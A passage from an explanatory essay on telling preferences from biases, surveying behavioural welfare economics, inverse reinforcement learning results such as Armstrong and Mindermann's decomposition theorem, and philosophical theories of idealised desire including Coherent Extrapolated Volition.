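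Her solution is to start from more basic desires. People want food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and they often combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards, for example when someone who wants healthy food misreads the label. But the basic desires are often too vague to determine a single right answer. Several ways of weighing them are then equally acceptable, so both of Joe's choices may be fine.

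This gives Bernheim and Rangel's method a better justification. An option that Joe never passes up for cabbage presumably serves his desires better than cabbage does, however he weighs them. When his choices vary with the display and there is no sign of a factual mistake, his desires probably don't settle the comparison, so it is accurate to leave the options unranked. The justification is weaker for the present-biased person, because a million dollars satisfies almost every desire better than $100 does. She took the $100 because she expected to give in later, so her reversal doesn't show that her desires are vague.

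Thoma also notes that correcting people's mistakes about how to get what they want is still a mild form of paternalism. Someone who lets people pursue goals she considers foolish may wonder why she should interfere when they pursue their goals badly.

### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, would stop measuring people's welfare by their preferences. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he proposes that a person gains whenever she keeps all her existing options and gets at least one more. He addresses his recommendations to citizens instead of an imaginary benevolent planner. Each citizen can see that extra options will help her get whatever she turns out to want, even if she wants different things on different days and sees nothing wrong with that.

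By this criterion, the cafeteria improves if it adds yoghurt but not if it removes the cake. Moving the cake to the back changes nothing, because customers still have the same options. The criterion can't compare two menus that each contain something the other lacks.

More options don't always help people. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when it is one of two flavours but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Sugden could answer that she was free to take the strawberry, and that shops shouldn't remove 28 flavours on her behalf. This answer is less attractive when the person is an addict who wants to stop, or when a supermarket uses the smell of baking to make people buy more. Thoma thinks Sugden gives up on comparing options too soon, because his arguments against purification don't rule out ranking options by the choices that people never reverse.

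### Choosing which value to give up

*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) traces these disagreements to the economists' own values. One is consumer sovereignty, the principle that whatever a person chooses in a given context is best for her in that context. Another is that what is best for her shouldn't depend on irrelevant features of the context. The two are compatible as long as she always chooses the same thing. But when Joe picks cake with one display and fruit with another, consumer sovereignty implies that what is best for him depends on the display, which the second principle rules out. Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty, and Thaler and Sunstein give it up. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by leaving Joe's two options unranked.

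Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think the most important value is a weaker one that ties welfare to choice. On this view, if someone always chooses A over B, A is better for her, and if she never chooses A over B, A can't be better for her. They would also trust a choice only if the person knows about any irrelevant influences on it. The director could put up a sign saying that most people take whatever is at the front. If Joe reads it and still takes the cake, she has less reason to think that the display misled him. But knowing about an influence isn't enough to make a choice trustworthy, since an addict may know exactly what is happening to him. Someone also has to decide which influences are irrelevant before telling Joe about them.

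### What carries over to the 2011 proposal

SuperReasoner is as much a problem for Freeman as for the economists. If Joe doesn't care about the position of his food for its own sake, but still takes whatever is at the front after Freeman's procedure has corrected his beliefs, no such function fits his choices. Freeman then has to call at least one of those choices a bias only because they don't fit together, although Joe has made no mistake that anyone can point to.

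The complaint about an agent in a shell is weaker against Freeman, because he offered the utility function as a compact description of behaviour, not as something people have inside them. Thoma's example about learning doesn't apply to him either, since his procedure removes false beliefs but doesn't add every true one. But he still has to choose whether the function should fit behaviour, which would keep the traveller's probability weights, or be coherent, which would remove them.

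Sugden's objection to planners applies to Freeman's AI, which would have been a planner for everyone. It doesn't help the commenter who asked how to tell which of his own intuitions were preferences and which were biases, because he was already free to choose any of his options and wanted to know which to take.

Bernheim and Rangel's method suggests a more modest version of Freeman's answer. A person's valid preferences would be the rankings she never reverses once we exclude choices based on demonstrable mistakes, and all other comparisons would be unsettled rather than biased. On this version, the traveller still prefers tea to coffee and is still mistaken about the station. But a single utility function could no longer represent a person's preferences, because it would rank the unsettled options too. Someone choosing between cake and fruit for Joe would have no preference of his to go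 by, so they would have to ask him or decide on other grounds.

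## Can preferences be read off behaviour?

Freeman thought the right utility function was the one that best compressed observations of a person's behaviour. Machine learning researchers have tried something similar since 2000, called inverse reinforcement learning. A program takes observations of a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. The reward function scores each state and action by how good it is for that person.

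Inferring preferences from behaviour can work well when people know what they are doing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes on this basis improved their overall quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But most programs that infer preferences assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. If a driver always takes the slow road by the river, such a program infers that she likes the river, when she may wrongly believe that the motorway is still closed.

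### Several goals can explain the same rational choices

Even if someone makes no systematic mistakes, more than one reward function fits her behaviour. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a change of scale. Rawat and Rust give a more troubling example, which we can apply to a woman who has cake for lunch on 80 per cent of days and fruit on the rest. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If we set the reward for each food to the natural logarithm of the fraction of days she chooses it, cake gets −0.22 and fruit gets −1.61, and the model predicts exactly how often she chooses each.

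It would do so whatever her reasons were. Perhaps she enjoys cake much more and eats fruit only because she feels better the next day. The logarithms mix her enjoyment with how she feels the next day. If the cafeteria introduced a cake as healthy as fruit, she would probably give up the fruit, but the model would still predict that she eats fruit one day in five.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that we can work out someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof assumes we already know how she turns her goals into actions.

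### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and irrationality. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a decomposition, a pair of planner and reward function that together yield it. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

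Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. The theorem makes precise Goetz's informal argument that more observations would not determine what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

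An AI that doesn't know someone's goals may serve her very badly. Its regret is the difference between the reward it earns under her real reward function and the most it could have earned. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the AI can't tell whether cake or fruit is right. If it always serves cake, it may lose 2 a day. If it alternates, it loses an average of 1 a day whichever is right. Serving cake more often would reduce the loss if she wants cake but increase it by the same amount if she wants fruit, so the AI can't guarantee a smaller loss.

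### Four explanations of Joe's lunch

Joe, the cafeteria customer, eats whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. Suppose he is the version of Joe who regrets the cake even while he is eating it. Here are four decompositions of his policy, with numbers invented for the first:

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | What an AI maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 for fruit, 0.4 for cake | Takes the food in front unless the other is worth at least 0.7 more | Fruit |
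| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes the food in front whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for taking the food in front, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest immediate reward | Whatever is in front |
| Double negation of greedy | −1 for taking the food in front, 0 otherwise | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Whatever is at the back |

Under the sensible decomposition, Joe values fruit more but is biased towards whatever is in front of him. Under the indifferent one, he wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. Under the greedy one, he is perfectly rational and his only desire is to do exactly what he does. Under the last one, he hates everything he does, and he always does it because he is perfectly irrational.

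We can build the same three odd decompositions for anyone. The indifferent planner outputs the person's policy whatever the reward function. The greedy planner receives a reward function R_π that gives 1 to each action in that policy and 0 to every other action. For the double negation, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the person's behaviour unchanged.

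The sensible decomposition also has a double negation, which gives −1 to fruit and −0.4 to cake. Its planner reverses the signs and then does what the sensible planner does. An AI that accepted this double negation would serve Joe cake every day. All of these decompositions predict the same lunches, so what he eats gives no evidence against any of them.

### Does simplicity favour the sensible explanation?

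Scientists usually deal with absurd theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest theory that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Freeman's design relied on it as well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a decomposition can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes a few extra lines of code. So no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
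2. A few lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the three odd decompositions. For the greedy one, the code only has to check whether an action matches the program's output.
3. The odd decompositions are therefore about as simple as any decomposition can be.
4. Adding two minus signs to the sensible decomposition takes hardly any code, so simplicity can't separate it from its opposite.

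Suppose the shortest program for everything Joe does has 10,000 lines and each conversion takes ten more. Then every decomposition has at least 9,990 lines, and the greedy one has at most 10,010.

If we build a utility function that gives 1 to whatever a person did from the raw record of her actions, requiring compression rules it out. But we can also build it from the shortest program for her policy. It then compresses her behaviour almost as well as anything could and predicts what she will do next, so Freeman's criterion doesn't exclude it.

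The four steps leave open whether the sensible decomposition is also close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer, because it has to include how biased a person is in every situation. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition has to specify the strength of this effect, called anchoring, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, as they did about Allais's gambles, so anyone who picks one decomposition adds information that isn't in the behaviour.

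They present this last part as a conjecture. They can't define "sensible" formally, since a definition would already solve most of the problem. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition is a single character. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought the regret result added little to Everitt's and that the argument about simplicity was the main contribution. The reviewer objected that the submitted draft did not justify its assumption about the complexity of bias, but found the authors' later explanation convincing.

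The argument still has a gap, because Joe's brain may work by applying a biased planner to a reward function, and the shortest program that generates his behaviour may do the same. That program would then contain the sensible decomposition, and the odd ones would be a few lines longer because they would have to add something to it. The sensible decomposition could therefore be complex and still be the simplest one available. The argument may also prove too much, since physicists' theories have similar rivals. Someone could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens.

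*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that defends the paper, explains why the problem matters more for preferences than for physics. It describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory without making mistakes because of it. But two theories of what someone wants can predict the same behaviour and still lead to very different results if an AI acts on them. A commenter on the post gave the example of an AI that should learn that a man drinks coffee only because of some limitation, and would rather not. The AI might also decide that he wants heroin, since he would seek it out after trying it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it.

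The gap shows that Occam's razor might pick the sensible decomposition. But that decomposition would be shorter by a few lines of code at most, and changing the programming language could easily reverse the difference. It seems unwise to infer whether Joe wants fruit or the opposite from so small a margin.

### Assuming that temptation is a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that observation alone can't establish. Earlier researchers had used some of these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A program that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues instead wrote a program that allows for false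 beliefs and present bias, and infers these together with the person's preferences.

In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to her and a meal at the café is worth 7, and she divides the value of anything in the future by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five. The doughnut is worth 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the meal 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the café is still two steps away. The doughnut is now worth the full 4 and the meal only 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.33, so she goes in.

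The program can therefore infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. After seeing a person choose doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. This is only slightly above even, but a program that did not account for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat her trip to the café as random.

People draw similar conclusions. Evans and colleagues showed 120 subjects two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either Alice's route or Beth's. Beth takes a longer way to the café to avoid the shop. The subjects thought the best explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Beth's detour is good evidence of what she wants, as is paying for software that blocks one's television. Alice's route is weaker evidence, because reading it this way relies on an assumption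 built into the program, that the values before discounting are what she really wants. We could just as well write a program that takes her choice at the door as what she really wants and treats setting out for the café as a mistake about what she would want when she got there.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give other examples of normative assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, which hardly anyone would dispute. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes, which many people would dispute. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing a complete list would be far too complicated, so developers would have to try some assumptions, see what the AI does with them and correct it.

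Gorman and Armstrong also simulated what happens if an AI treats whatever people do as what they want. A program that knew each user's preferences and weaknesses picked the video the user was most likely to finish. Users finished about 77 per cent of these videos, but were worse off on average than if they had done something else. When the program instead picked the videos users would most prefer, they finished only 46 per cent and were better off. The simulation shows why the distinction between preferences and weaknesses matters to anyone who uses engagement as a measure of value. It can't show which desires are weaknesses, because Gorman and Armstrong decided that in advance.

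*Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on aligning AI and institutions, argues that any method of eliciting preferences needs a theory of value and that researchers should admit this. Its example is the choice between asking people about their own consumption and asking about goods they share. A researcher who asks only about consumption has already assumed something about what is worth wanting.

### When mistakes are informative

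In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of listing them in advance. This approach still needs a starting point, such as the assumption that people are close to rational, or some tasks where researchers already know the goal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report that Shah's method did only slightly better than assuming people make random slips, a result his team blamed on the limits of their neural network.

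Chan and colleagues then asked how much an observer could learn about someone's goals if he knew exactly how that person was irrational. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody can check an inference about it. To their surprise, irrational behaviour often revealed more about a person's goals than rational behaviour did.

In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible sets of goals had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever her goals were, so an observer learned almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about her goals, because only someone with a certain goal would make that mistake.

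Inferring preferences from behaviour depends on knowing the person's bias. When the observer assumed that a person's mistakes were random but she was systematically biased, his guesses about her preferences could end up worse than if he had never watched her. Knowing roughly what kind of bias she had often helped a great deal, even if he was wrong about its strength. So we don't need a perfect model of a person's weakness for whatever is in front of them, but someone still has to tell the program that it is a weakness, and the simulation takes that as given.

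### Recent results on what behaviour reveals

More recently, Skalse and Abate have tried to establish exactly how much an observer can learn from behaviour. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so every practical model will be wrong somewhere. It derives exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred goals go wrong. A companion paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), covers people like Alice, whose present bias doesn't fit the usual model of discounting. It proves that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine what would be best for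 them.

Other researchers have made the models of people more realistic. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention, which would matter if Joe took the cake because he never noticed the fruit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays the same, since people are often still learning what works. For example, a new customer may try the cabbage once without preferring it.

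Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that someone is biased. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns which ones turn out well, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose a woman remembers every good restaurant meal correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good. If the local curry house is good 80 per cent of the time and the pizzeria 40 per cent, she will remember the curry house as good 90 per cent of the time (80 + 10) and the pizzeria 70 per cent (40 + 30). An unbiased woman whose local restaurants really were good that often would make each choice with exactly the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the choices can beat guessing, however long the observer watches.

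The observer in this proof doesn't know how good the food is. A friend who had eaten at both restaurants could notice that the woman overrated them. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to having a program infer preferences from a purchase log alone, but a weaker one to having people who know the restaurants infer them.

An observer who can intervene may do better. In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, the more someone expects a good result, the more likely she is to overlook a bad one. Suppose the observer arranges for her favourite restaurant to serve her one bad meal after another. If she is unbiased, she loses faith in the restaurant and goes elsewhere, but if she is biased, she overlooks the bad meals and keeps coming back. Provided she was confident enough to begin with, a long enough run of bad meals lets the observer tell the two cases apart as reliably as desired.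 Biechy and colleagues leave open whether only watching could also reveal confirmation bias. They also show that such a test reveals nothing about someone who notices every bad meal but forgets some of the good ones.

This is real progress on one kind of error, a distorted belief about how things turned out. But the test works because the model allows only two explanations. A customer who returns after ten terrible meals may be deceiving herself, or she may know how bad they were and be loyal to the owner. To rule out loyalty, the observer has to assume she cares only about the food.

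### Asking people what they want

Asking Joe what he wants doesn't formally help, because talking is also behaviour. He will say that he regrets the cake, and he may ask the director to move it out of sight, but we can extend the greedy decomposition so that he gets one reward for eating the cake and another for saying he wishes he hadn't. To learn anything from his words, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants. This is a normative assumption, but a modest one that we rely on even when we ask someone what they want for dinner.

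Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough to teach a program roughly what a preference is, so that it could then learn from everything else people have written about both, including psychology papers and novels. Without that rough understanding, the program might predict every word of a paper on anchoring and still not use the paper to separate biases from preferences. Armstrong also describes a pessimistic case, in which the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Seeing a high number on a card and tasting a better flavour can both raise what someone will pay for a bottle of wine, and a program that knows only this may put them in the same category.

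One commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated views, and such differences may show where people are biased. The comparison would reduce the number of assumptions we need, but approval has its own distortions. Freeman had already worried that he might praise worthwhile activities only because it sounded nice.

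### Shared psychology and knowledge of the brain

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, as Evans's subjects did about Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. We understand others partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because we are built in similar ways. So Joe's friends are in a much better position than the theorem might suggest. But a program would have to get the same assumptions from somewhere. In Armstrong's optimistic case, it could extract a reasonable copy of our ability to understand each other's minds from a few examples and an encyclopedia article on the subject. If that ability is entangled with the rest of the brain, he sees no principled way for a program to find it without already having it. Agreement also doesn't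 guarantee correctness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Armstrong's post, asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann suggests that it could. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Her call fits two opposite goals, but her reasoning would be different for each. If she wants money, she has worked out the odds and expects to win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that he has the unlikely cards.

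If the procedure in her head estimates her chance of winning from the cards and has her call when the chance is above a half, that would be good evidence that she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and has her call when the chance is below a half, she probably wants him to win. But to read this procedure from her brain, someone would have to establish that a certain pattern of activity stands for the chance of winning, and not for excitement or fear.

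Knowledge of the brain could still rule out many absurd decompositions. If Joe's brain compared the two foods and gave fruit the higher score, and a separate process then moved his hand to whatever was closest, it would be unreasonable to claim that he wanted nothing or hated everything he did. But if one process favoured fruit for his health and another favoured cake for pleasure, a scan would show both processes but not which one he ought to follow.

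## Reflection as the test of a preference

Many philosophers would let Joe himself decide between health and pleasure, provided he had more information and reasoned better than he does in a cafeteria queue. On their view, a preference deserves respect if he would still have it, or would come to have it, under those conditions. Such preferences are called idealised, and a want he would lose is an error. Unlike Freeman's proposal, this test doesn't require Joe's wants to fit a utility function.

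### Therapy, advisers and extrapolation

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". To test his craving for a daily slice of cake, Joe would repeatedly picture, as vividly as he could, everything known about its effects, at moments when the thought could affect his appetite. Brandt allowed no praise, blame or rewards, because he wanted only facts and logic to change the desire. The craving would be irrational if it faded, but rational for Joe if it persisted, even if everyone else thought it unwise.

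In 1986, Peter Railton replaced the patient with an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who is ill from dehydration and longs for a glass of milk, though milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his own body and made no mistakes in reasoning would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. This adviser isn't thirsty himself, so the test is what he would want for someone in Lonnie's condition.

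Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also requires the adviser to look for general desires that justify his particular ones, and to give up any that don't fit. Smith expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same thing for anyone in a given situation.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to everyone at once. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred will see that he wants box B.

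In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting other people. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want Steve's death in the sense that matters.

| Version | What changes | What stays fixed |
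|---|---|---|
| Brandt | How much she knows and how vividly she pictures it | Her desires, except where the facts alter them |
| Railton | The adviser's knowledge, imagination and reasoning | The condition and circumstances of the person who gets the advice |
| Smith | The same, and how well the adviser's desires fit together | Her circumstances, but not necessarily any of her desires |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and the influence of other people | The mind she starts with, including her wishes about which of her desires should count |

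All four versions of the test give Fred the diamond. They may differ about Steve, because Fred's hatred of him could easily persist however many facts Fred vividly considered. If so, Brandt would have to call the hatred rational, whereas Yudkowsky can discount it because Fred wants to be rid of it.

### Why informed desires should count

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) questions why a theory of value should improve people's desires at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if things are good for people only because people want them, it is unclear what an improved desire could be more accurate about. Someone who holds that view should apparently go by actual desires, but then milk is good for Lonnie because he wants it. Enoch suspects that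 philosophers ask what people would want with more information to reach answers they already believe on other grounds. He exempts those who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value, as many defenders of these theories do.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that the extra information is about the option, not about its value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between samples and make sure that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These steps don't assume that she ought to like a particular flavour. Sobel thinks that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage she imagines.

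This is a good reason to correct someone's picture of her options, but it doesn't justify everything in the table. The philosopher Dale Dorsey points out that idealisation can play very different roles in such theories. Fred could know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. Making him kinder changes the person who judges the option, so we need another reason to prefer the kinder Fred's judgement.

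Even true information can change a desire without correcting it. A woman who vividly pictured the bacteria in her husband's mouth whenever he leaned in might stop wanting to kiss him. Few people would conclude that kissing him had never been worth wanting. We could say that the bacteria are irrelevant or that she dwells on them too much, but then we are already judging which of her reactions to trust.

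### Lives that one adviser can't compare

In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati separately doubted that any adviser could know what all of a person's possible lives would be like. Sobel gave the example of a first kiss. An adviser who had tried many of someone's possible first kisses could no longer experience another one the way a person who had never kissed anybody would.

The same problem arises for whole lives, as when a young man who grew up in a strict religious community is deciding whether to leave. To know what each choice would be like for him, his adviser must experience staying as someone who has never lived elsewhere, and must also spend years outside. The adviser's memory of each life could be erased before he begins the next, but he needs to remember both to compare them, and then he sees the community as someone who has left it. Rosati also argued that only people with a particular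 character can appreciate some lives. An adviser who could appreciate them all might be so unlike the young man that it is unclear why the young man should listen to him.

Sobel still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for an account of what is good for people. His objection hardly matters for cake and fruit, since Joe has eaten both many times, but it matters much more for choices that would change what Joe cares about, such as emigrating or having a child.

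### Two orders of reflection

Even an adviser who could take in all the facts might reach different conclusions depending on where he started. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone who wants to be slim but has no opinion about liposuction. She will oppose it if she first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but she won't mind it if she first hears it described as an efficient way to get what she wants.

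Each of these descriptions is one-sided, like the arguments that Humphrey and Kruse gave their subjects about Allais's gambles. Hearing both sides need not remove the difference. Clara, for example, wants to lose weight, mildly dislikes the idea of liposuction, and has just learned that she could have it free and without risk. Two of her firm opinions seem relevant. She is proud of having run a marathon and would have refused a lift to the finish. She is also glad to own a washing machine and would never go back to scrubbing clothes by hand.

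| | Marathon first | Washing machine first |
|---|---|---|
| What she concludes from the first case | Anything to do with her body means more to her if she has worked for it | Effort isn't worth making if there is an easier way to get the same result |
| How she accounts for the second case | Laundry has nothing to do with her body, so she is happy to use a machine | In a marathon the running was the point, so a lift would not have given her the same result |
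| What she decides about liposuction | She refuses it | She has it |

Both versions of Clara know the same facts and have thought about the same cases. Each ends up with a principle that fits both of her firm opinions, and neither has contradicted herself. More information wouldn't obviously help, because neither is missing any.

If Clara's idealised preference is simply whatever she would want after reflecting well, there is no separate fact for either version of her to have missed. By contrast, if two detectives read the same evidence in different orders and accuse different people, at least one of them is wrong, because the order of reading can't change who committed the crime. The ice cream tester can treat a lingering taste of toothpaste as a distortion, because it isn't part of the ice cream. Clara's first conclusion also affects what she thinks next, but building on earlier conclusions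 is a normal part of reasoning.

We could show her both columns and let her choose. This would settle the matter if one seemed silly to her. If both still seemed reasonable, her choice might depend on which column she had read first.

### Improvement or manipulation?

A drug or a hypnotist could also change Clara's mind about liposuction, and any version of the test has to exclude them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with some sympathy for idealised preferences, argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that none is privileged. He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call it brainwashing, though after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. It is hard to say whether a better-informed version of her should be one who has read it.

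We might distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could persuade his audience of anything. This test doesn't rule out the novel, which works because of what is in it. But it also casts doubt on influences we don't usually call manipulation, such as growing up in a particular town, since most people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there.

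Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to give the person full information and rely on the facts alone, but more information might not settle Joe's choice, as the case of SuperReasoner suggested. Another, which Yudkowsky partly adopts, is to use the person's own views about how to reason. But people can be as divided about how to reason as about anything else, and a wish to be rid of a desire is just another desire. This approach also implies that someone who prefers to stop asking questions early could never be wrong to do so.

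The remaining option is to use the views about reasoning she would have after idealisation. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. It isn't enough that she would approve of the procedure afterwards, since people who join a cult usually approve of their conversion.

So the test is circular. We asked what Joe would want after better reasoning because we couldn't tell his preferences from his errors, but we need some way of telling them apart to decide which changes would be better reasoning and which would be manipulation.

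Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, tries to define improvement without listing the right answers in advance. It counts changes as improvements if they come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This rules out changes caused by drugs and hypnosis, but probably not those caused by the novel. Yudkowsky's version also includes some increase in self-control. Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, which was the original question in Joe's case.

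The circularity matters less in simple cases, where we can recognize an improvement without a complete theory of good reasoning. Lonnie wants to feel better and milk would make him feel worse, so almost anyone would agree that telling him about dehydration is an improvement.

### When the end points differ

One reply is that we can only start from the judgements we have and use each to correct the others. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, in which a person's particular judgements and general principles support one another. Views about good reasoning can be part of it too. If a method of reflection led Joe to give up all his friends, he could count that against the method. This is a fair description of how careful people think, and it explains how Joe can criticise his reasoning without first finding a perfect standard. But Clara reaches an equilibrium in both columns of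 the table. Reaching one shows that her views fit together, but it doesn't rule out that she could have ended up with others that fit just as well.

We can also accept several permissible end points of reflection and rely on what they share. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks. Doing so would therefore be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagree about much else.

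Yudkowsky suggested a similar caution. He used "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would want, "muddle" for contradictions in it, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He thought that the more spread, muddle or distance there was, the less an AI should act on what the person would want, and that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify protecting the cheesecake we have. He had second thoughts about including such rules in the AI's starting design, because they might make it too hard to correct later.

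Arbital applies this kind of caution to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could work out what she would ask for once she had learned that her preferences are circular. If her answer varied greatly with how we explained this, we could give her the topping she would choose from all three or the one she would enjoy most, or simply let her pick. On the same principle, nobody should arrange or forbid Clara's operation on the grounds that she would agree after enough thought.

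The danger is greater when other people do the reflecting. Yudkowsky warned that in everyday life a helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily accept, because people are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and too fond of running each other's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should normally accept that.

Carlsmith would let people overrule even their idealised selves. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and its values. Carlsmith regards idealised selves as advisers, and thinks that a person sometimes has to create her values by choosing, because there is nothing further to discover. This view fits Clara well, but it is less useful to a trustee who has to choose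 for her.

### Armstrong's averages

Armstrong's procedure is meant for an AI that must act for someone whose values conflict. He wanted it to be adequate rather than elegant. It should avoid anything disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value should strongly influence the result unless it conflicts with the person's other values.

The AI gives each of her values a weight for how strongly she holds it, and records what that value approves or disapproves of, including other values. The more complicated version of Joe thinks that small pleasures matter and also that he should keep his resolutions. Say these values have weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and that each completely disapproves of the other. Whichever the AI considers first keeps its full weight, which the AI then subtracts from the other, stopping at zero. Armstrong has the AI do this in every possible order and take the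 average:

| Considered first | Weight of pleasures | Weight of resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasures | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Resolutions | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

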